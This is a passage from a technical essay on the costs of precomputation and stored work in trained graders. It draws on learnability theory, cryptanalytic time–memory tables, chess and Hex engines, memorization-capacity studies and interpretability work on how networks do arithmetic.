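$$f_k(x) = G_{x_n}\big(\cdots G_{x_2}(G_{x_1}(k))\cdots\big).$$

The $2^n$ possible inputs correspond to the leaves of a binary tree with root $k$. Evaluating the function on one input follows the path from the root to that input's leaf, which takes $n$ applications of the generator. Keeping one bit of the result gives a yes-or-no function.

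Suppose a learner trains on labelled examples of $f_k$ for a random key $k$ and then predicts the label of a new input noticeably more often than half the time. It could then be used to distinguish $f_k$ from a coin-flip function, whose new values cannot be predicted better than by guessing. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the two, so no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing, whatever its architecture or training method. But a small circuit with $k$ built in computes $f_k$ without error. For a 128-bit key, perfect weights need only 128 bits of information that useless weights lack, but efficient training cannot find those bits.

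The examples do contain those bits. Each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 200 examples the chance that any wrong key still fits is roughly $2^{-72}$. A search through all $2^{128}$ keys would identify the right one, but it would take too much computation, and more data would not change that.

In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that similar limits apply to much simpler targets, including constant-depth threshold circuits, which resemble small neural networks. Their proof uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can encrypt random bits to produce as many training pairs of ciphertext and correct answer as needed, just as a developer can multiply primes. The decryption rule with the key built in is a small circuit. A learner that predicted the rule's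 output even slightly better than chance would break the encryption, which for some schemes would disprove the assumption that factoring is hard.

In these results the target function is random, a setting that *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls heuristic learnability. A learner succeeds if it does well on average over the choice of both target and input, so it may fail on rare targets or inputs. For the class of all small circuits, the paper cites a result from the 1990s that turns a learner that slightly beats guessing on every efficiently samplable distribution into one that predicts very well. Pseudorandom functions rule out both kinds of learner.

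The theorems show that training can fail to find good weights even when they exist. But they use functions designed to be unlearnable, which people do not usually ask graders about, so they do not establish how often training fails this way on essays, proofs or computer programs.

### Finding satisfiability circuits with an NP oracle

In 1996, Nader Bshouty, Richard Cleve, Ricard Gavaldà, Sampath Kannan and Christino Tamon showed that a trainer with an oracle for NP problems and some random bits can find good circuits for satisfiability whenever they exist.

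The trainer starts with all circuits of size $s$ as candidates, of which there are at most $s^{3s}$. In each round, it uses the oracle to draw some of the remaining candidates nearly at random, and takes their majority vote as its grader. It then looks for a formula on which this grader is wrong. Self-reduction makes this an NP question, because a grader that is wrong on any formula must somewhere do one of three things: accept a formula but reject both formulas that result from setting its first variable, reject a formula but accept one of those two, or misjudge a formula with no variables left. The oracle finds such a case and labels the formulas involved, and the trainer discards every candidate that gets any of these labels wrong. If the majority of a reasonably large sample is wrong on a formula, at least about a quarter of all remaining candidates are wrong on it too, so each round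 removes at least about that many.

After at most about $7 s \log_2 s$ rounds, or around 70,000 for circuits with 1,000 gates, the grader makes no mistakes. The process takes polynomial time, not counting the oracle's work, provided that circuits of size $s$ exist. Marshall and colleagues restate the general theorem, which covers every language $A$ in P/poly, although the oracle may then need access to $A$ itself.

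The procedure is a little like training a network on the cases it gets wrong, with a perfect adversary to find them. It is circular, because an NP oracle is already a satisfiability solver. But a developer would need the oracle only once, while preparing the circuit, and the circuit would then answer alone. Arora and Barak's imagined government project divides the work the same way. The oracle would also break the pseudorandom functions above, because checking whether some key fits a set of examples is an NP question. Every theorem about small circuits that can't be learned therefore depends on P being different from NP.

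### Stored information and stored work

The word "advice" applies to both the 128-bit key and a circuit that solves satisfiability, but the two are valuable for different reasons. The key supplies information that has no shorter description, and once someone has it there is no further work to do. The circuit might have a very short description, such as "the first correct circuit of this size in alphabetical order", and all its value would then lie in the work of finding the circuit that fits the description.

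The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and it measures the information in the string. If limiting the program's running time makes this length much larger, the string contains work that cannot be redone within that limit. In 1988 Charles Bennett defined a measure of this work, called logical depth, as the time that a program of nearly the shortest possible length needs to print the string. A string of a million zeros is shallow, and so is a string of a million random bits, because a near-shortest program prints either one quickly.

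| String | Information | Work needed to rebuild it from a short description |
|---|---|---|
| A random 128-bit key | 128 bits | Almost none |
| The first million entries of the halting sequence | About 20 bits and a short program | More than any computer could ever do |
| Weights fitted to generated data | The generating and training code and the random seeds | At most the whole pipeline |
| Weights fitted to labels from people or measurements | The same, and whatever the examples add | At most the pipeline, and the labels may record much more |

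The random seeds in the third row may account for many bits, but they contain no information about the subject, and another seed would usually have worked as well. A yes-or-no label adds at most one bit, so a million verdicts from human graders add at most a million bits, though the choice of questions and any written explanations can add more. By comparison, the weight file of a 7-billion-weight model contains about $10^{11}$ bits.

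For weights fitted to generated data, this gives a limit that applies to a single finite model. Suppose the pipeline performs $10^{26}$ operations, about $2^{86}$. The pipeline can test at most that many keys of a 128-bit pseudorandom function, so unless the function has a weakness, the chance that the right key ended up in the weights is at most about one in three trillion. The limit applies to total work, which a developer may spread over billions of questions or concentrate on a few. For some problems, though not all, one large computation greatly reduces the work needed for every later question in a family.

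## Precomputation with known costs in cryptography, chess and Hex

Cryptographers have long used precomputed results, and they count both the work of preparing them and the work they save. Their examples show how much a large precomputation can help a device with little computing power, and how many times the results must be used before they save more work than they took to prepare. In chess and the board game Hex, trained networks store the results.

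### Hellman's tables

A cipher scrambles data using a secret key of $K$ bits. Suppose an attacker has the encryption of a known message, such as a block of zeros, and wants the key. Trying every key takes up to $2^K$ encryptions per target. The attacker could instead encrypt the zero block once under every key and store the results. Each target would then take one lookup, but the table would have $2^K$ entries. In 1980 Martin Hellman found a compromise between these two methods, which *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) restates for the modern cipher AES.

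Let $f(k)$ be the encryption of the zero block under key $k$. With 128-bit AES keys, the output is as long as a key and can serve as the next key. The preparation starts from $2^n$ different keys, applies $f$ to each of them $2^n$ times in a row, and stores only the first and last key of each chain. These $2^n$ entries cover about $2^{2n}$ keys. An attacker who knows $f(k)$ but not $k$ applies $f$ repeatedly to that value and looks up each result among the stored chain ends. If $k$ lies on one of the chains, a match turns up within $2^n$ steps. The attacker then runs that chain forward from its start to the key just before $f(k)$, which is probably $k$. Encrypting a second known message confirms it.

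Chains sometimes merge, and from that point on they are identical and cover no new keys. This limits $n$ to about $K/3$. One table then covers only a fraction $2^{-K/3}$ of the keys, so the attacker builds $2^{K/3}$ tables, each with a slightly altered $f$. For a 30-bit key, that means 1,024 tables of 1,024 chains. The attacker stores about a million entries and takes about a million steps per key, whereas trying every key takes half a billion on average. Building the tables takes about as much work as one full search through the keys, so the attacker saves work overall after a few targets.

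### A table for discrete logarithms

Discrete logarithms need more computation in advance. The problem is to recover $x$ from $h = g^x$ in a fixed group with $\ell$ elements. The standard method is a walk that looks random but follows a fixed rule. At each step, it multiplies the current element by one of about twenty fixed elements, chosen by a hash of the current element. After about $\sqrt{\pi\ell/2} \approx 1.25\,\ell^{1/2}$ steps, the walk returns to an element it has already visited, and comparing the two ways it got there gives $x$.

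To build a table, Bernstein and Lange start walks from powers $g^y$ with known $y$ and let every step multiply by a known power of $g$, so the exponent is known all along the way. Each walk stops at the first element whose last $t$ bits are zero, which takes about $2^t$ steps on average. The table stores that end point and its exponent. To find a new $x$, the solver starts a walk at $h \cdot g^y$ under the same rule. If it touches any element that an earlier walk visited, it follows that walk to the same end point, and the stored exponent reveals $x$. (If it misses, the solver tries another $y$.)

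A table of $2^t$ end points represents about $2^{2t}$ elements, and a new walk of $2^t$ steps hits one of them with probability about

$$1 - e^{-2^{3t}/\ell}.$$

This becomes large once $2^t$ is near $\ell^{1/3}$, so the table needs about $\ell^{1/3}$ entries. Building it takes on the order of $\ell^{2/3}$ multiplications. In the refined version that Bernstein and Lange tested by computer, each later logarithm takes about $1.77\,\ell^{1/3}$ multiplications.

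For $\ell = 2^{60}$, the table has about a million entries and fits in some 16 megabytes. A logarithm takes 1.9 million multiplications with the table and 1.34 billion without it, which is over 700 times as many. If the constant in front of $\ell^{2/3}$ is 1.24, building the table takes 1.36 trillion multiplications, and it has paid for itself after

$$\frac{1.24 \cdot 2^{40}}{1.25 \cdot 2^{30} - 1.77 \cdot 2^{20}} \approx 1{,}017$$

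uses. The number of uses needed grows roughly as $\ell^{1/6}$.

This calculation assumes that a solver without a table throws away its work after each problem. Bernstein and Lange cite earlier methods that keep the end points from each solved problem and reuse them on the next. For $U$ problems in the same group, with $U$ well below $\ell^{1/4}$, these methods cut the work per problem by a factor of $\sqrt{U}$. A thousand logarithms take about as much work as 32 solved separately, far less than building the table. At this scale, the table makes every answer fast, including the first, but doesn't save work overall.

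In both examples the attacker can also check the result, here by raising $g$ to the power $x$, so a faulty table wastes time but cannot lead anyone to accept a wrong answer. A grader that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" gives its user no such check.

### Algorithms that exist and algorithms that somebody has

A cryptographic system offers $2^{128}$ security if no algorithm that does less than $2^{128}$ work breaks it with high probability. This definition covers every algorithm that exists, including those with a table written into them, and counts only the work of running the algorithm. Bernstein and Lange illustrate this with a toy program that returns any of the first eight digits of π after three nested yes-or-no tests. If skipped branches are not counted, a program of this kind prints any of the first $2^k$ digits in $k+1$ steps without computing π. A 258-step program of the same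 sort breaks P-256, an elliptic-curve group of about $2^{256}$ elements that secures much of the traffic on the web.

A definition that Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway published in 1994 counted only steps, so it allowed such programs. In 2000 they began counting the program's length as well, which rules out the giant table but not the table of $\ell^{1/3}$ entries. Bernstein and Lange conclude that an attack on P-256 exists whose running time and length add up to about $2^{85}$. A program that prints this attack takes about $2^{170}$ steps, and they conjecture that nobody will ever print it. The attack doesn't threaten users of P-256, but the standard conjecture that P-256 offers $2^{128}$ security is false as its proponents state it.

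Bernstein and Lange calculate that even if an attacker spreads the preparation over $2^{40}$ targets, about a trillion, it still takes $2^{130}$ steps per target, more than breaking each one from scratch. They also reject the idea that underestimating the computation an attack needs is harmless because it makes users more careful. Users have limited computing budgets, so someone who strengthens one parameter of a signature scheme against an impossible attack may weaken another to compensate and lose several bits of real security.

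For hash functions, cryptographers had known of the difficulty for years. SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as outputs, so two of them must share an output. Such a pair is called a collision. A very short program that prints a collision therefore exists, but nobody has it. In *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006), Rogaway proposed theorems that rely on this distinction between a program existing and someone having it. Such a theorem gives an explicit procedure that turns any attack on a larger protocol into a collision, so if nobody has a collision, nobody has an attack. Bernstein and Lange object that "explicit" has no settled definition. If it means only that the procedure appears somewhere in the proof, an absurdly long proof can list every possible pair and "explicitly give" the right one.

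Adleman's theorem guarantees that a good advice string exists but does not provide one. The developer of a trained grader has a specific set of weights, but nobody knows how good they are. Proving that some setting of the weights would grade every question correctly therefore reveals little about the weights the developer has.

### Charging for the table

Bernstein and Lange consider several ways to repair the definition, and recommend two of them.

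One of the two is to measure cost in hardware, as chip area multiplied by running time. A table takes up area throughout the computation. For $\ell = 2^{60}$, a chip that holds a million entries for about two million steps costs on the order of $2^{40}$, against $2^{30}$ for the method without a table. Running as many walks in parallel as there are stored entries reduces the cost to about $\ell^{1/2}$, but then the table gives no advantage, because the area used to store an entry could be used for computing instead. By their analysis, this removes nearly all the impossible attacks, except some with a very low chance of success.

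The measure is useful for graders too, because a weight file occupies memory for as long as the grader runs. But many verdicts can share one copy of the weights, so the hardware needed per verdict depends on how many the machine produces at once.

Their other recommendation, constructivity, is to count an attack only if a small program with limited running time can print it. The size limit prevents the program from containing a copy of the attack, and the time limit prevents it from spending $2^{170}$ steps building the table. Every precomputed attack in their paper fails this test.

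A grader trained on generated data passes the test if the limits cover the pipeline that produced it, because somebody has run that pipeline. Human labels are harder to fit into the definition because they make the printing program larger. Bernstein and Lange consider a similar objection, that people working together have written many gigabytes of software and so are not a small program. They reply that a small program could in principle simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves and does the same work. This defends the size limit, but the simulation would probably exceed any realistic time limit.

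They also consider uniformity, which requires a single algorithm to work against a whole family of systems, such as RSA encryption with keys of every length. Complexity theorists would think of this first, since uniform algorithms cannot take advice. But Bernstein and Lange recommend against it, because users rely on particular systems, and a claim about the whole family does not settle how hard it is to break RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Fixing the length at 3,072 allows the precomputed attack again. One could define other families, such as $2^{128}$ variants of AES, but cryptanalysts have little reason to study variants that nobody uses. Most security theorems would also have to be restated for families.

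The same reasoning applies to graders. The size and running time of the training process distinguish a grader whose weights took a month to compute from one whose weights took a minute. Uniformity doesn't, because any single weight file is formally a uniform algorithm.

### Endgame tables and chess without search

A chess endgame tablebase is a lookup table that stores the result, with best play by both sides, of every position with a given small number of pieces. The program that builds it works backwards from checkmates, which it marks as lost for the player to move. It then marks as won every position from which some move leads to a lost one, and as lost every position from which all moves lead to won ones. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Volunteers completed the Syzygy tablebases for seven pieces, including the kings, in 2018. These cover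 more than 400 trillion positions in about 18 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position. Arbitrary results would need more than one bit each, so the compression relies on regularities in chess. An eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred.

For the rest of the game, engines such as Stockfish search millions of possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of that search a network could store in its weights. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days, or 24 years. They trained transformers on the labels, the largest with 270 million weights. The network grades a proposed move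 in a given position by estimating how likely it is to win. To play, it grades every legal move and picks the best, without looking ahead.

The network can't be storing the labels one by one. Each label is one of 128 levels, which takes up to 7 bits to record, but even at 32 bits per weight the file has only 0.6 bits per label. The network also isn't mostly recalling positions from training. Only 1.33% of the test puzzles began from a position in the training data, yet the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles completely, compared with 99.8% for the Stockfish setting that had labelled the data.

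The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, its teacher, was rated 2713 with 50 milliseconds per move. These ratings imply that the network would score about 8% of the points against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings against people and against programs may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

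Its other weaknesses come from grading each position in isolation. The input leaves out earlier positions, so it can't detect when a repetition is about to cause a draw. When it is winning overwhelmingly, several moves get the top grade, and it may switch between winning plans without completing any. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check such positions and choose the move, so in these cases the player did use search. They also call their models too slow for computer tournaments. A position has about 30 legal moves, and each needs its own pass through the network. By the usual estimate of two operations per weight per token, that comes to about $10^{12}$ operations per position.

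Later networks are stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a network from the Leela Chess Zero project reaches grandmaster level with a single forward pass per position. But its only games against a human in that study were five wins over a player rated above 2100, which is well below grandmaster level. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that the strongest engine in May 2025 was a newer version of Stockfish, which still used search. Stored evaluations have made search more effective but have not replaced it.

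### Training in exchange for search

Measurements are cleaner in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. During AlphaZero training, a network plays against itself, uses a tree search to improve on its choice of moves, and learns from the resulting games. Jones rated the networks against each other and against a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

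Jones also varied how much the 9×9 networks searched while playing, from 1 position to 512. For each tenfold increase in training compute, the player needed about 15 times less compute during play to reach the same strength. This continued until the search was down to one position and the network relied entirely on its stored judgement. Jones had thought of computation during play as much "cheaper" than computation during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, whereas training has to improve play over the whole range of positions.

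If the rate holds, the compute $t$ needed per move falls as $C^{-1.18}$, where $C$ is the training compute. For a player who will make $Q$ moves, the total $C + Qt$ is smallest when

$$C = 1.18\,Q\,t,$$

so the cheapest plan spends slightly more on training than on all later play. Jones measured the exchange on a single board size, in a game simple enough for networks to reach perfect play.

For language models, the closest counterpart is a 2023 hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes it as a rule that doubling training compute while halving compute per answer leaves performance unchanged. Under this rule, total compute for a given performance is lowest when it is split equally between training and use. The rule is a modelling assumption, and recent experiments show a more complicated relationship.

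In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer by making several attempts. They count the training of a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens as $6ND$ operations, and $k$ attempts as $2Nk$ operations per token. If the number of operations for answering is fixed, a smaller model can make more attempts. For example, 140 billion operations per token are enough for one attempt by a model with 70 billion weights, or 77 by one with 900 million. The researchers fitted formulas to 106 small models on eight tasks and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more data than under the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight. The tested models all had fewer than a billion weights, so the predictions for large training runs are extrapolations. The additional small models they trained in the predicted range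 performed better than models that followed the usual rule.

A grader cannot use this result directly, because it counts a question as solved if any of the $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of that is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

This is sensible for programs that a test suite can check, but not for verdicts. A grader that flips a coin ten times will almost certainly produce the right verdict at least once, but nobody can tell which flip was right. More attempts help a grader only through something like a majority vote, which works only if each attempt is right more often than not.

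Even for answers, the benefit of extra attempts depends on having a good way to choose among them. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a reward model picks the best of $k$ candidates. In this setting, drawing more candidates is better than adding training data if the reward model is good and the task is easy, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. So some of the work that seems to happen at answering time may depend on how the grader that selects the answers was trained.

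Writing out longer reasoning is another way to use more compute per answer, and it doesn't always reduce the compute needed for training. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with models trained on another model's examples to write out long reasoning. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights needed a fifth as much training compute as a reasoning model with 3 billion weights to reach similar accuracy. The reasoning models also wrote 7 to 15 times as much text as ordinary models of the same size. On open-ended tasks, the reasoning models came much closer to the best available trade-off between accuracy and compute per answer.

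In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), the search happens in advance, during a single training run. A small model learns to suggest concepts that steer a larger model towards different attempts at a problem. Each training step uses 1,024 generated answers and 1,024 calls to a judge for every problem, and these take up about 94% of the step's running time. After training, the small model adds one call per problem, which takes little compute.

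### Stating the cost of a verdict

A fair account of a grader's resource use should report the one-time work, the storage and the work per verdict separately, because each can be large while the others are small.

| Stored work | Done once | Storage | Per answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithms, $\ell = 2^{60}$ | About $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ multiplications | About 16 megabytes | 1.9 million multiplications | 1.34 billion multiplications |
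| Seven-piece chess tablebase | A pass through every position, many times over | About 18 terabytes | A few lookups | A search that may have to look hundreds of moves ahead |
| Chess network of Ruoss and colleagues | 24 years of engine time for labels, and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations of training | About 1 gigabyte | About $10^{12}$ operations per position | 1.5 seconds of Stockfish per position, with stronger play |

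The figure for one-time work has to include producing the labels as well as training. Whoever reports it should also state whether it includes training the general model the developer started from, since most language-model graders are adapted from models that someone else trained.

How much the one-time cost matters depends on use. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of machine translation, treats training as a fixed cost that the cost of answering soon overtakes. With the operation counts of Roberts and colleagues, we can estimate when that happens. If a grader processes $m$ tokens per verdict, the total work of grading matches the work of training after

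$$Q = \frac{6ND}{2Nm} = \frac{3D}{m}$$

verdicts, whatever the size of the model. A model trained on 2 trillion tokens that reads and writes 2,000 tokens per verdict reaches this point after 3 billion verdicts. If it writes out long reasoning and uses 20,000 tokens per verdict, it takes 300 million. A popular general-purpose model may pass either number quickly, whereas one trained from scratch to mark a single national examination probably never will.

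The computation counted for each verdict should include every pass through the network, every repeated attempt and every call to an outside program. The chess player's total therefore includes the time Stockfish spent choosing its moves in winning positions. Each figure also needs an error rate for a stated set of questions, because the three kinds of stored work in the table differ in reliability. Anyone can check the logarithm table's answers, and the tablebase is exact for every position it covers, but the network's reliability is limited by its labels and by the training that fitted it to them.

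## Experiments on what trained networks store and what they compute

Unlike a logarithm table or a chess tablebase, a trained network comes with no list of the answers it stores. Researchers have to find out by experiment how much of its behaviour comes from stored answers and how much from a procedure that would also work on questions that weren't in its training data.

### Bits per weight

Random data give the cleanest measure of storage, because a network can predict them only by storing them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers with about 100,000 to 20 million weights on sequences of 64 tokens, choosing every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token from that vocabulary carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a network gives a sequence $x$ the probability $p(x)$, a standard compression method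 can use the network to write $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. The network has therefore stored

$$704 + \log_2 p(x)$$

bits about $x$. An untrained network that treats all sequences alike saves nothing, and one that predicts $x$ with certainty saves all 704 bits.

Morris and colleagues added up the savings over each training set and enlarged the sets until the total stopped rising. With 16-bit weights, it levelled off at about 3.5 bits per weight on average. With 32-bit weights, the average was 3.83, so doubling the size of the file increased what it stored by only 9%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because training may miss better settings of the weights. This matters less for graders, because their weights also come from training.

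Facts are closer to what a grader needs than random strings are. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, gave them random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers, and trained networks on their biographies. Each person's details carry about 48 bits, so 20 million biographies contain roughly a billion. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the fewest bits a system must store to match a network's accuracy on these facts. By this measure, networks of many sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, so storing the billion bits would take about 500 million weights. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the networks reached about 1 bit per weight.

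They also rounded the weights of trained networks to see how many of the digits mattered. Rounding to 8 bits did no damage, but rounding to 4 bits did serious damage.

| Experiment | Bits present in each weight | Bits stored per weight | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 32 | 3.83 | 12% |
| Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 16 | 3.51 | 22% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 8 | 2 | 25% |
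| Allen-Zhu and Li, the same after further rounding | 4 | 0.7 | 18% |

Two studies from 2026 tested settings nearer to a grader's. Developers often adapt a general model by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the model's own weights stay fixed. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits of random data per adapter weight on a model with 1.5 billion weights. That too is a lower bound, since the training was short and the method ignores partly learned sequences. (With some smaller models, the same method gave a reading of zero on the largest dataset, although the adapter had learned something about random tokens in general.)

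*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had networks attach a random label to each input, as a lookup table of arbitrary verdicts would require, and measured a capacity of about 0.8 bits per weight. The networks were tiny, and the smallest held only about 5,000 bits, so extrapolating to billions of weights is uncertain. The disagreement between estimates makes little difference to the counting argument. For the 7-billion-weight file, capacities between 0.7 and 3.5 bits per weight lower the longest questions for which every verdict fits from 36 bits to between 32 and 34.

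It is harder to say how much real knowledge this amounts to. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-weight model could hold more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They believe these some 20 billion words contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge, and they assume every fact appears often enough in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic calculation from 2024, in which storing all the facts in the public database Wikidata takes about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

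How the training data present a fact also affects whether the network stores it. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much worthless text. With 100 appearances per useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web page carries its site's name, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. So two graders of equal size can differ greatly in what they store, even if the same facts appeared equally often in both training sets.

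### When the text no longer fits

A network can predict ordinary text without having stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training line that states all 31 digits of $2^{100}$. A network that can do arithmetic predicts the digits whether or not it has seen the line. To separate storage from this kind of general ability, they compared each network with a reference model trained on much more text, and counted text as stored only to the extent that the network predicted it better than the reference model did.

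They then trained networks on growing amounts of web text, with duplicates removed. The networks stored individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Past that point their predictions on new text began to improve, presumably because they no longer had the capacity to store each passage separately. Once the training set was large enough, a network completed passages from it no more often than passages it had never seen.

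Large language models are far beyond that point. One model that Morris and colleagues mention has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens of training text, so it cannot contain most of that text. But it has ample room for popular exam questions, standard theorems and famous mistakes, which recur all over the internet.

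Checking from outside whether a typical passage was in the training data is also difficult. The usual test is based on how well the model predicts the passage. Morris and colleagues tried this on a network with about 1.5 billion weights. The test scored 0.96 when the network was trained on 19 million sequences but 0.55 when it was trained on 171 million, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most commercial models are trained on far more data per weight than this. So if the test does not detect a question, that is by itself poor evidence that the question was absent from a grader's training data.

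### Addition on a circle

Capacity measurements limit the size of the table a network could store, but they cannot show what procedure it computes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, identified a procedure by reverse-engineering a network small enough to understand almost completely. The network had one transformer layer, and its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and return the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

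A complete table of the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The network had over 200,000 weights, so it probably had room for the whole table. At first it behaved like a table, with perfect answers on the training pairs and poor ones on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

By then the network was doing trigonometry. It represented each number $a$ by the values $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, with $w = 2\pi k/113$ for a few whole numbers $k$. This places the numbers around a circle, where adding means turning further and 113 steps lead back to the start. The usual identities, such as

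$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

give the position of the sum. The network then scored each possible answer $c$ by adding up $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over its values of $w$. For 50 + 80, the correct answer is 17, because $130 - 17 = 113$ and every cosine equals 1. With only one value of $w$, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is uncomfortably close. The network used five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and a wrong answer that nearly fits one circle is usually well off on the others.

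Regular patterns in the weights had suggested this account, but such patterns can be incidental, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by altering the network's computation. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They also replaced the network's final scores with the best-fitting sum of cosine terms, and the error on unseen pairs dropped from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. The part of the scores that this formula left out was evidently noise or leftovers from an earlier stage.

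There were leftovers because the network had for a while contained both a table of memorised examples and a procedure for computing answers. The procedure formed gradually, well before test accuracy rose, and accuracy jumped only when training removed the stored examples. Weight decay, a term in the training objective that penalises large weights, removed them. Without some such penalty, the networks did not generalise at all. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats a network's output on this task as the sum of contributions from memorised examples and the trigonometric method.

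Even on this simple task, networks can learn different procedures that give the right answers. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes later work that found transformers using either this method, nicknamed the "Clock", or a different one called the "Pizza". A network trained on one simple task also differs greatly from a language model, which uses the same weights for arithmetic and everything else.

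### Sums inside language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four pretrained language models complete prompts such as "226 – 68 =". They focused mainly on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights and reads any number up to 1,000 as one token. To find the relevant parts, they ran the model on one prompt, replaced a single component's activity with its activity on another prompt, and measured how far the answer shifted. By their measure, a small part of the model accounted for 96% of its performance on these prompts.

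For each operation, the model's answer depended mostly on about 3,200 neurons spread over the second half of the model. Each neuron became active for a recognisable class of problems and raised the scores of certain answers. One neuron, for example, responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even, or when the answer left a particular remainder on division. No single neuron computes 158, but their small increases add up, and 158 gets the largest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

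They matched 91% of the neurons to such rules by a fixed criterion and then switched groups of them off. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on sums where the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. Choosing neurons separately for each prompt had a larger effect. Switching off neurons from rules that applied to a given sum did far more damage than switching off equally many from rules that did not. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 well-chosen neurons per layer left almost no correct answers at every stage of training they examined. They found no sign that the model had begun with a table and replaced it later, as the small network did.

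The model also gets some sums wrong. In a sample, the failed sums had, if anything, more applicable rules than the correct ones, but those rules pushed slightly less strongly towards the right answer. The whole account calls for some caution, for reasons that Nikankin and colleagues partly acknowledge. People invented the categories of rules, a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently, and the search for relevant parts of the model used only sums that it had got right.

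A larger system shows a similar mixture. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on relatively few inputs, which makes it easier to label than a neuron. They could then trace which features led to an answer.

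To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, about 92. The other worked on the last digits, and its crucial step was a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the answer is 95. The last-digit features amount to the addition table that children memorize.

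Such a table is useful because a single neuron cannot directly detect that two numbers add to 5. A neuron adds up separate contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums have the same total contributions. Neither 1 + 3 nor 2 + 4 equals 5. A network can avoid this problem by recognising particular pairs first and combining them a step later.

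Anthropic's researchers tested the tracing by suppressing features in the real model. Without the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, so the labels are only approximately right. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model uses the 6-and-9 feature outside explicit arithmetic. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, the model predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. Swapping in the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998, which shows that computations other than "36 + 59 =" reuse the table's entries.

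The same approach works for facts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore looked up two facts in sequence, though it also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Someone who saw only the answer could not have distinguished these routes.

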